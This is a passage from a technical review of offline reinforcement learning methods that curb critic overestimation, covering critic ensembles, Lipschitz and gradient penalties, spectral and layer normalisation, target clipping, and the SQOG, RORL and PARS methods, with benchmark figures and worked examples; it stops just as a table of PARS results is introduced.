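Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the spread between critics to choose the action in the Bellman target. They start from the policy's action and move a limited distance in the direction that most increases a lower confidence bound, the mean of two critics' predictions minus their standard deviation. For two critics, this bound is the lower prediction, so the method needs no extra networks. Adding it to TD3+BC raised the average AntMaze score from 27.3 to 70.9. On medium data for HalfCheetah, the average error of the value estimates fell from 133 to 17.

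However, the step does not always lead towards safer actions. If both critics extrapolate the same upward trend, their lower bound also rises, and the target action moves further from the data. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the new action is less uncertain than the policy's own, but maximising the bound can favour a more uncertain action if its predicted value is high enough.

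### What ensembles cost

An and colleagues measured training on medium data for Hopper, where their methods needed the most critics.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2 critics | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N, 500 critics | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC, 50 critics | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Using 500 critics only doubled the training time because a graphics processor can run many small networks in parallel. Ghasemipour and colleagues report a larger slowdown on older hardware. MSG ran at 64% of single-critic speed with 4 critics and 11% with 64 critics, while CQL ran at 27%.

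They also tried ensembles that need less compute. Sixty-four critics that shared every layer but the last ran at 88% of the speed of a single critic. In AntMaze, though, this design and two other compute-saving designs failed with most settings. Critics that share most of their weights probably also share most of their extrapolation errors.

Another way to reduce computation is to combine a smaller ensemble with other remedies. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* uses 4 critics in AntMaze and 10 for locomotion and the simulated hand, alongside layer normalisation and a penalty on impossible actions. All these measurements come from small networks, and separate critics become less practical as networks grow. On the RL Unplugged benchmark, Ghasemipour and colleagues were limited to networks about a sixtieth the size of those used by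 competing methods. MSG matched or beat those methods on every task except making a simulated humanoid run, which seemed to require the larger networks.

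## The case for smoothness constraints

An ensemble detects doubtful predictions by comparing several critics. A smoothness constraint needs only one critic, and limits how quickly its predictions can change from one action to another. Its supporters point out that similar actions usually have similar consequences. A robot that applies slightly more torque at the knee, for example, lands in almost the same place and collects almost the same reward. If a critic's prediction rises sharply between two nearly identical actions, the critic is probably wrong. The constraint prevents such rises, so the critic can't value an action far above a similar recorded one.

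### What a limit on the slope rules out

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the critic has the constant $K$ with respect to the action, then for any action $a$ and any recorded action $a_0$ in the same state,

$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0)| \leq K\,\|a - a_0\|$$

With $K = 10$ and a distance of 0.3, the two predictions can differ by at most 3. If the network predicts a value of 50 for the recorded action, its prediction for the unseen action must lie between 47 and 53.

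In principle, this is enough to stop the runaway growth. Suppose that rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, that the policy's next action is always within distance $d$ of an action recorded in that state, and that the critic matches its targets. Let $M$ be the highest prediction for any recorded pair. No target can exceed $r_{\max} + \gamma(M + Kd)$, so

$$M \leq \frac{r_{\max} + \gamma K d}{1-\gamma}$$

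With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $Kd = 3$, the critic's predictions can't exceed 397. This limit is still almost four times the largest possible true value, 100, but it rules out predictions in the trillions.

The bound limits the size of an error but not its sign, so a prediction can be too high as well as too low, and the actor is trained to choose actions with high predictions. The bound also loosens with distance from the recorded action. HalfCheetah has six joints, with torques between −1 and 1, so two actions can be up to 4.9 apart. At that distance, $K = 10$ allows the predicted values to differ by 49.

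The straight-line critic of the running example passes any reasonable test of this kind. The recorded values rise with a slope of 1 at action 0, so a critic that fits them needs a $K$ of at least 1. Action 1 is 0.6 away from the nearest recorded action, so $K = 1$ allows any prediction there from 0.39 to 1.59. The overestimate of 1.11 requires a slope of only 0.2. A $K$ below 0.2 would rule it out, but a critic with so small a $K$ couldn't fit the data.

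### How steep the true values can be

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, derive a value for $K$ from the task. They make two assumptions. A small change in an action changes the immediate reward by at most $L_r$ times as much, and it changes the policy's next action by at most $L_\pi$ times as much, with $L_\pi < 1$. The effect on the reward $k$ steps later is then at most $L_\pi^k L_r$. Adding these effects with discounting gives $L_r/(1-\gamma L_\pi)$ for one component of the action, and for $N$ components

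$$\|\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\| \leq \frac{\sqrt N\, L_r}{1-\gamma L_\pi}$$

Hopper has three action components. With $L_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slope can't exceed 3.4 if $L_\pi = 0.5$, or 15.9 if $L_\pi = 0.9$.

The proof has a gap. It lets an action affect later rewards only through later actions, but real actions also change the state. If a controller always pushes with the same force, whatever the state, its next action never depends on the last one, so $L_\pi = 0$ and the bound shrinks to $\sqrt N L_r$. Yet if the first push sends the robot over an edge, the robot loses all its later rewards, even if the immediate reward hardly changes. The formula supports the idea that slopes stay moderate where an action's effects fade, but practitioners can't use it to choose $K$.

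A dataset can't determine $K$ either. Two recorded actions with very different values set a lower bound on $K$, but however many records there are, the value function may change more steeply where there are no data.

### Penalising the slope directly

The most direct way to impose smoothness is to add the critic's slope to its loss. Gao and colleagues use the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a}\Big[\max\big(\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)\| - 1,\; 0\big)^2\Big]$$

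which is zero wherever the slope is at most 1. They sample $a$ at random from the whole action range, although recorded actions and the policy's own actions worked about as well. The threshold of 1 has no special meaning, because slopes scale with the rewards.

The penalty is designed for datasets that mix expert behaviour with much worse behaviour. TD3+BC often fails on them. In states that only the random policy visited, the actor learns to avoid the recorded actions because they are bad. Its imitation term no longer holds it near the data there, and the critic's slopes explode. The table gives scores on Walker2d as the share of random data grows, where TD3BC++ is TD3+BC with the gradient penalty and one other change.

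| Random share of the data | TD3+BC | TD3BC++ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 100.8 | 105.2 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 97.8 | 102.9 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 77.0 | 67.6 |

TD3BC++ also weakens the imitation term for recorded actions that the critic rates poorly. In ablations on Walker2d, the gradient penalty alone prevented complete failure on the mixtures with a lot of random data, and adding the weaker imitation term restored expert-level scores. Plain TD3+BC didn't have this problem on Hopper, where it scored about 112 on every mixture. On mixtures from the simulated hand, IQL had a slightly higher total score than TD3BC++.

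The penalty can also be too strong. On the ordinary medium dataset for Hopper, TD3+BC scored 99.5, but TD3BC++ with $\lambda = 1$ scored only 30.8. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.02 raised the score to 100.1. Gao and colleagues recommend values from 0.01 to 0.05 for mixtures of expert and medium data, and from 1 to 5 for mixtures with a lot of random data. The right strength can therefore vary by a factor of 100 or more and, like TD3+BC's $\alpha$, is hard to choose from logged data alone.

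Computing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which is slower than an ordinary update, so Gao and colleagues apply it only every fifth step. Training with both changes took 173 minutes, modestly longer than the 160 minutes for TD3+BC.

### Limiting the weights

*Spectral normalisation* limits the slope through the network's weights. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' largest singular values. If these are 5, 4 and 2, the constant is at most 40. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value reduces the limit to 1. (Layer normalisation, by contrast, leaves the weights alone.)

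Computing a layer's largest singular value exactly would be slow, but one step of an iterative approximation per update is accurate enough, according to *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), which applies spectral normalisation to a walking policy. It multiplies the last layer by an adjustable coefficient so that the Lipschitz constant $K$ can differ from 1. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) instead reduces a layer's largest singular value to a chosen limit only when it exceeds that limit. With three layers and a limit of 2 each, $K$ is at most $2^3 = 8$.

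Spectral normalisation limits how fast values can change with the state as well as with the action, which can be far too strict for a critic. Hopper's state has 11 components. If each has a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen states are typically about 4.7 apart, and with $K = 1$ their values for the same action can differ by no more than that distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values may differ by almost 100. A penalty on the action gradient does not directly limit how much values differ between states, so the critic can still distinguish good states from bad ones. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient with respect to the state, and it performed much worse.

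Most of the evidence for spectral normalisation comes from online learning, where new experience corrects the critic's errors. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) normalised a single layer of a standard Atari agent, which then matched the performance of Rainbow, a more elaborate agent. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) also reports that critics did best with only their largest layer normalised. But if the other layers can still grow, the critic as a whole has no fixed Lipschitz constant. Gogianu and colleagues recovered most of the benefit by adjusting the size of the parameter updates instead, so the gain may come more from steadier optimisation than from smoothness.

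*ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes normalising every layer as detrimental when many copies of the environment run in parallel, and suggests that forcing $K$ to 1 over-regularises the critic.

### Smoothing near the data and pessimism beyond it

A third approach changes the input slightly and penalises the resulting change in the prediction. This makes the critic smooth only around the chosen points, whereas spectral normalisation of every layer constrains it everywhere. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, apply this penalty around recorded states, mainly to train a policy that tolerates sensor errors, which make a familiar state look slightly unfamiliar. On Walker2d, they found that tiny changes to the observed state could greatly shift CQL's predictions and damage its policy.

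RORL takes a recorded pair $(s,a)$, keeps the action, and searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ for the altered state $\hat s$ that makes the following loss largest:

$$(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\min(\delta,0)^2, \qquad \delta = Q(\hat s,a) - Q(s,a)$$

It then trains the critic to reduce that loss. With $\tau = 0.2$, a rise of 1 adds 0.8 to the loss and a fall of 1 adds 0.2. The loss penalises rises more because smoothing can itself cause overestimation. If a safe state lies beside a dangerous one, a symmetric loss pulls the dangerous state's value up as strongly as it pulls the safe one's down.

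RORL therefore combines smoothing with an ensemble of ten critics. PBRL penalises disagreement between critics at recorded states, and RORL extends this penalty to altered states, using the actions the policy would take there. A smoothness term also penalises the policy for acting differently in neighbouring states.

RORL averaged 85.7 on 15 locomotion datasets. EDAC's published average is 82.9 with up to 50 critics, but it averaged 71.2 when Yang and colleagues reran it with ten. The plain ensemble of ten critics scored 50.8. RORL's policies also held up better than either ensemble's when observations were deliberately altered.

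In the ablations, all on medium data for Walker2d, smoothing the critic contributed only a little to this success. Without the uncertainty penalty on altered states, the score dropped close to that of the plain ensemble. Smoothing the critic had the least effect of the three additions under altered observations, though it helped stabilise training when the observations were accurate. The smoothing term's weight in the benchmark runs was only 0.0001, and $\varepsilon$ was at most a hundredth of a standard deviation.

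The form of the smoothing mattered more. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 or 1 gave worse results than not smoothing the critic at all. Setting it to 0 also gave poor results, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overestimation at recorded pairs. This presumably happens because training can remove a rise in value from a recorded pair to its neighbour by increasing the recorded pair's value instead of lowering the neighbour's.

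For linear value functions, RORL has a tighter theoretical performance guarantee than PBRL. The proof assumes that neighbouring states have nearly equal true Bellman targets, on the basis that training makes the value function smooth. But training can't smooth the rewards or the physics, so the assumption fails near an edge where a slightly different state leads to a fall.

The search for the worst altered state uses the most computation. A thousand updates took 29.6 seconds, compared with 12.7 for the plain ensemble and 32.4 for CQL.

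### Training unseen actions towards recorded ones

RORL smooths over states and uses pessimism for unseen actions. In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) smooth over actions and argue that existing methods are too pessimistic about unseen ones. In their view, constraints stop the critic from generalising even where the data support it, so it undervalues good unseen actions. They call this the *over-constraint issue*.

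Their remedy applies to unseen actions inside the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs or in a limited margin around it. It gives such an action the value of a nearby recorded action instead of a low value. For infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that predictions for two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by at most the order of $\sqrt d + 2d$, with factors that depend on the network and the inputs. Inputs in the hull or its margin are a limited distance from the data, so their predictions can differ only by a limited amount from those at nearby recorded pairs. The paper calls this a safety guarantee, but it doesn't limit how far the predictions are from the truth. For example, if a car should swerve left or right around an obstacle, driving straight into it is still an action inside the hull.

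The algorithm, SQOG, makes unseen actions by adding random noise $\eta$ to recorded ones. Its critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a+\eta)-\bar Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

The bar means the program treats the recorded action's value as a fixed number. This loss therefore doesn't pull that value towards the unseen action's value, whereas RORL's loss can. The method uses the actor from TD3+BC.

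The main theorem assumes that the critic is already accurate for recorded pairs and that the unseen action's true value is within $\epsilon$ of its neighbour's predicted value. If the unseen action's own prediction is more than $\epsilon$ from the neighbour's, a small enough update brings it closer to the true value. This is because a prediction more than $\epsilon$ above the neighbour's must also be above the true value, so lowering it reduces the error. Likewise, a prediction more than $\epsilon$ below the neighbour's must be too low, so raising it reduces the error. If the prediction is already within $\epsilon$ of the neighbour's, the theorem guarantees only that the error stays below $2\epsilon$.

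In the running example, the straight-line critic predicts 1.04 for action 0.65. The true value is 0.9775, and the neighbour at 0.4 has a value of 0.99. Training the critic towards the neighbour's value cuts the error from 0.0625 to 0.0125. But if the noise never exceeds 0.25, no target covers actions beyond 0.65, and the network extrapolates from 0.65 as it previously did from 0.4. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that actions far from the data remain an open problem.

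The assumption that recorded values are accurate is harder to meet, because bootstrapping inflates them. If a recorded value is 20 too high, smoothing makes its neighbours 20 too high as well. Yao and colleagues argue that the values will be accurate if the policy stays close to the behaviour policy. Yet for most tasks they set TD3+BC's $\alpha$ to 150 instead of 2.5, which makes the imitation term 60 times weaker relative to the value term.

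### SQOG's value estimates and scores

To check whether SQOG's values are more accurate, Yao and colleagues used a simulated cart that balances two linked poles and has a one-dimensional action. They trained on a million steps from a single policy and picked the two states that occurred most often. For each state, they varied the action across its whole range in steps of 0.01 and compared the critic's value for each action with the average return from 1,000 simulated runs.

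The data hardly contained the best actions in either state. TD3+BC failed to estimate their values accurately, while SQOG followed the measured curve closely in most places. This is direct evidence that caution can cause a method to miss good actions. But the test covers only two states of a simple task, and because the values were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it can show whether a critic ranks actions correctly but not whether all its values are too high. On three locomotion datasets, the difference between scaled predictions and measured values also shrank during training.

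SQOG averaged 70.7 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC and 68.4 for MCQ. SQOG trained in 0.4 hours and MCQ in 8, because adding noise takes much less computation than training MCQ's model of the behaviour policy. On eight datasets from the simulated hand, SQOG scored a total of 149.6, compared with 123.3 for MCQ.

Smoothing seems to take over the role of the imitation term. With $\alpha = 150$, the average score on six locomotion datasets was 30.8 without noise and 79.7 with it. Adding the smoothing loss to BRAC, a method that penalises KL divergence from the behaviour policy, raised its average from 23.4 to 67.9. Yao and colleagues did not test TD3+BC with a moderately larger $\alpha$ and no smoothing, so part of the gain over TD3+BC may come from the weaker imitation constraint.

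SQOG's results depend heavily on the noise, which it draws from a normal distribution and cuts off at a limit. The table shows how the results changed as Yao and colleagues widened the noise range.

| Standard deviation and limit of the noise | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | 30.8 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 64.1 | 56.2 |
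| hopper-medium-replay | 22.3 | 19.4 | 100.9 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 49.2 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 35.8 |

On the medium-replay data for Hopper, only the chosen setting works. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, every increase in noise lowers the score, and Yao and colleagues suspect that those data are already varied enough. The kind of noise also matters, and uniform noise with the same limit of 0.5 averaged 49.9.

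The best setting also samples actions fairly far from their recorded neighbours. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and a limit of 0.5, about 40% of the noise values end up exactly at the limit. For Hopper's three joints, the typical distance between a sampled action and its recorded neighbour is about 0.66, on a scale where each torque runs from −1 to 1. An argument about nearly identical actions doesn't obviously apply at that distance.

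### Cliffs in the value function

The value of an action can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground or a gripper loses its hold, and a smooth critic has to represent these jumps as gradual changes. Yao and colleagues concede that the true function in their simulators "could be irregular or even stepwise".

Suppose a robot steers towards a narrow door. Steering angles within 0.05 of the centre take it through and have a value of 1, while all others hit the wall and have a value of 0. If a critic with $K = 10$ correctly predicts 0 where the wall begins, it can predict at most $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ in the middle of the door. If the robot could instead turn back for a value of 0.6, it would never use the door, however many successful passages the data contain. Fitting this sharp change takes a larger $K$, which loosens the bound at every other action.

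Blurring can also make a dangerous action look safe. If a driver always passes 30 centimetres from a parked car, the log contains no collisions. SQOG would train the value of a steering angle that goes slightly closer to the car towards the value of the recorded angle, because the two angles are similar, even if the closer one caused a crash. CQL would lower the closer angle's value, but it would also lower the values of harmless angles on the other side.

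## The case for normalising the network

Smoothness constraints limit how steeply a critic's predictions can change. Yue and colleagues focus more on how far an update's effects spread. They argue that values diverge because training a plain ReLU network on recorded actions raises its predictions for distant actions even more. They propose correcting how the network generalises while constraining the policy as little as possible.

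The case for normalising the network starts from the deadly triad of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. Policy constraints make learning less off-policy and pessimistic value estimates weaken the bootstrapping, but neither changes the network. A policy constraint also has to be tuned for each task, and it limits how far the policy can improve on poor data. If normalisation stopped updates at recorded actions from inflating predictions for distant actions, a much weaker constraint might be enough.

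### A limit on the output

The change they recommend is *layer normalisation*, or LayerNorm. For a single input, a layer of $d$ units computes a list of weighted sums $z$. LayerNorm subtracts their average $\bar z$ and rescales the result to a fixed length:

$$\psi(z) = \sqrt d\;\frac{z - \bar z}{\|z - \bar z\|}$$

The ReLU units then receive $\psi(z)$ instead of $z$. This keeps the pattern of the sums but removes their overall size, so (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) both become roughly (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39).

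Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, use this property to bound the critic's output. Let $v$ be the weights of the last layer, and leave aside the bias terms. Then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |v^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(z))| \;\leq\; \|v\|\,\|\psi(z)\| = \sqrt d\,\|v\|$$

They give the bound as $\|v\|$ alone, which is correct if the normalised list has length 1. With the definition above, its length is $\sqrt d$, or 16 for a layer of 256 units. If $v$ has length 8, no prediction can exceed $8 \times 16 = 128$, whatever the action. A plain ReLU network with the same last layer has no such limit, because its activations can grow with the input.

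Ball and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has to predict a point's distance from the origin, from examples inside a circle of radius 0.5. Outside the circle, the plain network's predictions kept growing, while those of the normalised network stayed bounded. (The true distance also keeps growing, so the bounded predictions are safer but not necessarily more accurate.)

RLPD learns online and draws half of each training batch from an offline dataset. Its critic was meant to avoid diverging while still letting the policy try unfamiliar actions, since some of those might be good. LayerNorm suited this because it doesn't pull the policy towards the data. On complex tasks, RLPD's critics diverged without LayerNorm and stayed stable with it. However, RLPD can use new experience to correct any remaining overestimates, which is not possible offline.

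*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) repeats the common claim that, with LayerNorm, predictions for unseen actions are unlikely to greatly exceed the values in the data. The inequality doesn't establish this. If recorded values are around 10 and the bound is 128, an unseen action can still have a predicted value of 100. Training can also lengthen $v$, which raises the bound. Whether values diverge depends on how an update at one action changes the predictions at others.

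### Keeping updates local

Yue and colleagues found that training a plain network at (0.1, 0.2) changed its prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as its prediction at the training point. When they added LayerNorm, the influence was greatest at the training point and decreased with distance, as one would expect of a measure of similarity.

With LayerNorm, the tangent kernel between a point and any other point along a ray provably stays below a constant instead of growing with distance. The kernel contains the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights, and that gradient includes the input as a factor, which is large far from the origin. But LayerNorm divides by the size of the activations, which grows at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

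A critic with two weights shows what this does to the feedback loop. The straight line $wa + b$ has the features $(a, 1)$. Rescaling them to length 1, as a simplified form of normalisation, gives

$$f(a) = \frac{wa + b}{\sqrt{a^2 + 1}}$$

The kernel between two actions is now the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which can't exceed 1. For the plain line, training at 0.4 moved the prediction at 1 by 1.21 times as much as the prediction at 0.4. With the rescaled features, the ratio is 0.92. If the value of action 1 enters the target for action 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target now rises by only 0.91 for each unit rise in the prediction at 0.4. The gap between target and prediction therefore closes, as it would for any other unseen action.

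A deep critic has no such guarantee. A constant upper limit on the kernel may still be too high to prevent divergence, and Yue and colleagues describe their argument about the eigenvalue as intuitive, not rigorous. On Baird's counterexample, an ordinary linear critic diverges, but they found that normalising its features made it converge.

### LayerNorm against other regularisers

Yue and colleagues compared LayerNorm with familiar alternatives by training TD3 on medium-expert data for Walker2d, without a delayed target network. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to prevent divergence. Weight normalisation, which controls the length of a layer's weights separately from their direction, reduced both the divergence and its eigenvalue measure. LayerNorm kept the eigenvalue low and the value estimates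 stable.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its average and spread over a batch of examples. A network using it started with a fairly low eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue later rose and the predicted values swung widely. Yue and colleagues suspect this happened because the critic and the target share these statistics. The critic evaluates recorded actions and the target evaluates actions chosen by the policy, so one set of averages suits neither.

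They then added each kind of normalisation to *Diffusion-QL*, which resembles TD3+BC but has a policy that can represent several distinct actions in the same state. These are the scores on the two large AntMazes in 2023:

| Critic | large-play | large-diverse |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer normalisation | 72.7 | 66.5 |

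Across all six AntMaze datasets, Diffusion-QL averaged 80.8 at the end of training with LayerNorm and 29.6 without it. The best checkpoints without LayerNorm averaged 75.4, so training produced good policies in most runs, but they later deteriorated. With LayerNorm, the best checkpoints averaged 87.4, and most of that performance remained at the end of training.

Part of the gain came from training the policy more often on transitions from successful attempts, which Yue and colleagues did on the medium and large mazes. Without this reweighting, the average with LayerNorm was 73.1, still far above 29.6 but slightly below the 74.4 of MSG with four critics.

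The placement of LayerNorm also mattered on large-play, where the score was 0 with only the first of the critic's three hidden layers normalised, 17.8 with only the last and 72.7 with all three. This is hard to explain by the bound alone, because normalising any one layer limits the output for given weights. On large-diverse, however, every version scored between 60 and 77. The learned scale and shift that usually follow the normalisation made almost no difference.

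### Weaker constraints and less data

If LayerNorm prevents divergence, a method that uses it should need less imitation. Yue and colleagues tested this on large-play by varying the weight of Diffusion-QL's imitation term from 0.5 to 10. At 0.5, the plain version reached a decent score at first, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. At 10, the policy never got out of the maze, because it copied the recorded walks too closely and most of them lead elsewhere. With LayerNorm and a weight of 0.5, the values converged and the policy performed well throughout. The curves come from three training runs per setting, but they support the central claim that, on these data, the plain critic needed so much imitation to stay stable that the policy performed poorly.

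In a harder test with only 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, every method diverged without LayerNorm. The next table gives total scores over the nine datasets. Matching the expert on all of them would give 900.

| Method, 1% of the data | Without LayerNorm | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC | 70 | 228 |

Even the better of these results averages only 33 per dataset. LayerNorm stopped the critic from exploding but could not supply the missing information. With all the data, it changed the scores only slightly. Supporters can cite this as evidence that LayerNorm is safe to add everywhere. It also suggests that divergence was no longer limiting these methods on full locomotion datasets, where the existing constraints already control the values.

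These experiments mostly add LayerNorm to methods that already restrain the policy or the critic. Yue and colleagues tested it on DDPG, whose policy has no imitation term, using 10% and 50% of the locomotion data. LayerNorm raised DDPG's scores significantly, even with a delayed target network and a second critic already added. In online learning on Hopper and Walker2d, soft actor-critic stayed near zero without LayerNorm or a delayed target network, but with LayerNorm alone it did as well as the standard version, which uses the delayed network.

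### Clipping the target

A more direct way to limit the values is to cut off any target that is out of range. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, do this in a method called TD7, whose target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(Q(s',a'),\; \min_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D} Q(s,a),\; \max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D} Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The limits on the next-action value used in the target are the critic's lowest and highest predictions for recorded state-action pairs, which the program estimates from the batches it samples. If those predictions range from 0 to 90 and the critic predicts 500 for the policy's next action, the target uses 90 instead.

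Fujimoto and colleagues added clipping to TD7 because the critic's extra inputs had made its value estimates unstable. TD7 trains a separate network to predict the next state, and gives the critic that network's representations of the state and action as extra inputs. The critic's action-dependent inputs therefore grow from a handful of torques to hundreds of numbers. In online training on a simulated four-legged robot, the value estimates jumped, and rewards dipped at the same moments. Reducing the number of inputs could help, but clipping stabilised the estimates without removing any inputs.

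Clipping gives a tighter limit than a smoothness constraint. Let $M$ be the highest prediction for a recorded pair. No target can exceed $r_{\max} + \gamma M$, so if the critic matches its targets,

$$M \leq \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100, the largest value any policy could have. The Lipschitz constraint in the earlier example allowed a value of 397.

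TD7 clips the predictions used in the critic's targets to a single range for the whole dataset, so the limit is loose in poor states. If the policy's next action is worth 5 and the critic predicts 80, clipping at 90 changes nothing. The actor also still maximises the unclipped predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues reason that clipping only has to hold until new experience corrects the error. No new experience arrives offline, and the offline version of TD7 adds TD3+BC's imitation term. This version scored a total of 784 on nine locomotion datasets, against 671 for TD3+BC. They credit the gain to TD7's extra inputs, so it is only weak evidence for clipping.

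### Bounded values in the wrong order

A policy depends on which action has the highest prediction, and limiting the size of predictions doesn't determine that. Suppose the rescaled two-weight critic fits the recorded values of 0.75 at action 0 and 0.99 at action 0.4. The weights are then $w \approx 0.79$ and $b = 0.75$, and no action can have a prediction above $\sqrt{w^2 + b^2} \approx 1.09$. At action 1, where the true value is 0.75, a plain line through the same two points predicts 1.35 and the rescaled critic predicts 1.09. The rescaled critic's error is smaller, but action 1 still has the highest prediction of all permitted actions, so a policy that maximises either critic chooses action 1.

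*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports the same problem in trained critics. With LayerNorm, the actions that maximised the critics' outputs had norms between 0.94 and 0.99 of the largest possible, almost exactly the same as without it.

The paper trained these critics only on recorded next actions, so there was no feedback loop for LayerNorm to break. In ordinary training, LayerNorm could prevent the values at the edge from spreading and growing. But the actor would still move to the edge unless something else held it back, so the paper calls for predictions beyond the data to be lower as well as bounded. Because a network has no data on the true values there, the paper defines good extrapolation by the shape of the predictions: outside the convex hull of the recorded actions, they should stay below the best value inside it and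 level off or decline with distance.

### Larger rewards

The paper's method, PARS, builds on TD3+BC and pursues this in two ways. The first is to multiply every reward by a constant $c$ while using LayerNorm. This scaling affects extrapolation, which is surprising because it multiplies all true values by $c$ and leaves the best policy unchanged.

In this explanation, a new network's predictions start close to zero everywhere. Positive targets raise the predictions for recorded actions, and the kernel determines how much the predictions for other actions rise with them. If the network represents unseen actions very differently from recorded ones, their predictions stay near zero and the policy does not favour them. Larger targets are supposed to encourage this separation by requiring finer distinctions between inputs. For example, five flat steps can approximate the line $y = x$ between 0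 and 1 to within 0.1, but they approximate $y = 5x$ only to within 0.5, so keeping the same accuracy takes more steps. LayerNorm matters because it stops the network from meeting larger targets simply by enlarging its activations.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a normalised network could still multiply its last-layer weights by $c$ and reproduce the old function exactly at the new scale. The effect must come from training, where the starting weights and step size stay the same while the targets grow.

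The evidence for the effect is reasonably direct. In a version of the distance experiment by Ball and colleagues, the network was again trained only on points within 0.5 of the origin, but with the distances multiplied by a factor $c$ of up to 100. LayerNorm alone reduced the predictions outside the circle but left them above those inside. As $c$ increased, the predictions outside became noticeably lower and remained closer to zero even far from the circle. Without LayerNorm, increasing $c$ brought no such improvement. The kernel also changed as the explanation requires. At $c = 1$, a point on the edge of the data had gradients very similar to those of points outside, and at $c = 100$ they were less similar.

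In the paper's AntMaze experiments, some units were *dormant*, meaning they output zero and contributed nothing to the prediction. In critics with LayerNorm, raising $c$ from 1 to 100 reduced the share of dormant units from 91–94% to 54–58% on three datasets. A network with more active units can distinguish inputs more finely, and the scores also rose.

### Penalising impossible actions

The second part of PARS pushes down predictions for actions that no robot could carry out. If a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, the program samples torques between 100 and 200 in either direction, or between 1,000 and 2,000 in AntMaze. The critic's loss becomes

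$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\in\mathcal A_I}\big[(Q(s,a) - Q_{\min})^2\big], \qquad Q_{\min} = \frac{c\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\mathcal A_I$ is the set of sampled impossible actions and $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward. $Q_{\min}$ is thus the lowest value a policy could have. In AntMaze it is 0.

Unlike CQL's penalty, this one never applies to an action that the policy could take, so it can't directly lower the value of a good action. It also has a fixed target, so the predictions don't keep falling indefinitely. The data keeps the critic's predictions up nearby and the penalty keeps them down far away, which is meant to make them slope downwards in between.

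LayerNorm helps explain how a penalty at 1,000 times the limit can have an effect. Far out in any direction, the normalised activations hardly change, so the prediction approaches a constant, which the penalty sets. In the two-weight critic, that constant is $w$ itself, and forcing it to zero would ruin the fit to the data. A network with hundreds of units has enough freedom to fit the data and satisfy the penalty.

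The *guard interval* is the space between the permitted range and the sampled actions that are penalised. In the paper's experiments, performance suffered when the penalised actions were close to the permitted range, presumably because the penalty also lowered predictions for useful actions. But a wider interval leaves more room for the critic's predictions to remain high as far as the motor's limit and fall only beyond it. The loss does not require them to start falling where the data end.

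The paper proves that a related update rule converges. That rule assigns $Q_{\min}$ to every input outside the convex hull of the data, and gives unseen inputs inside the hull the average value of nearby recorded pairs. The actual algorithm does neither explicitly and relies on the network to produce such values. The proof therefore doesn't establish that possible but unseen actions receive lower values than recorded ones.

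### How PARS performs

The table gives average final scores from the paper's comparison. ReBRAC is a later refinement of TD3+BC. The AntMaze column includes two "ultra" datasets from a maze larger than those in D4RL.

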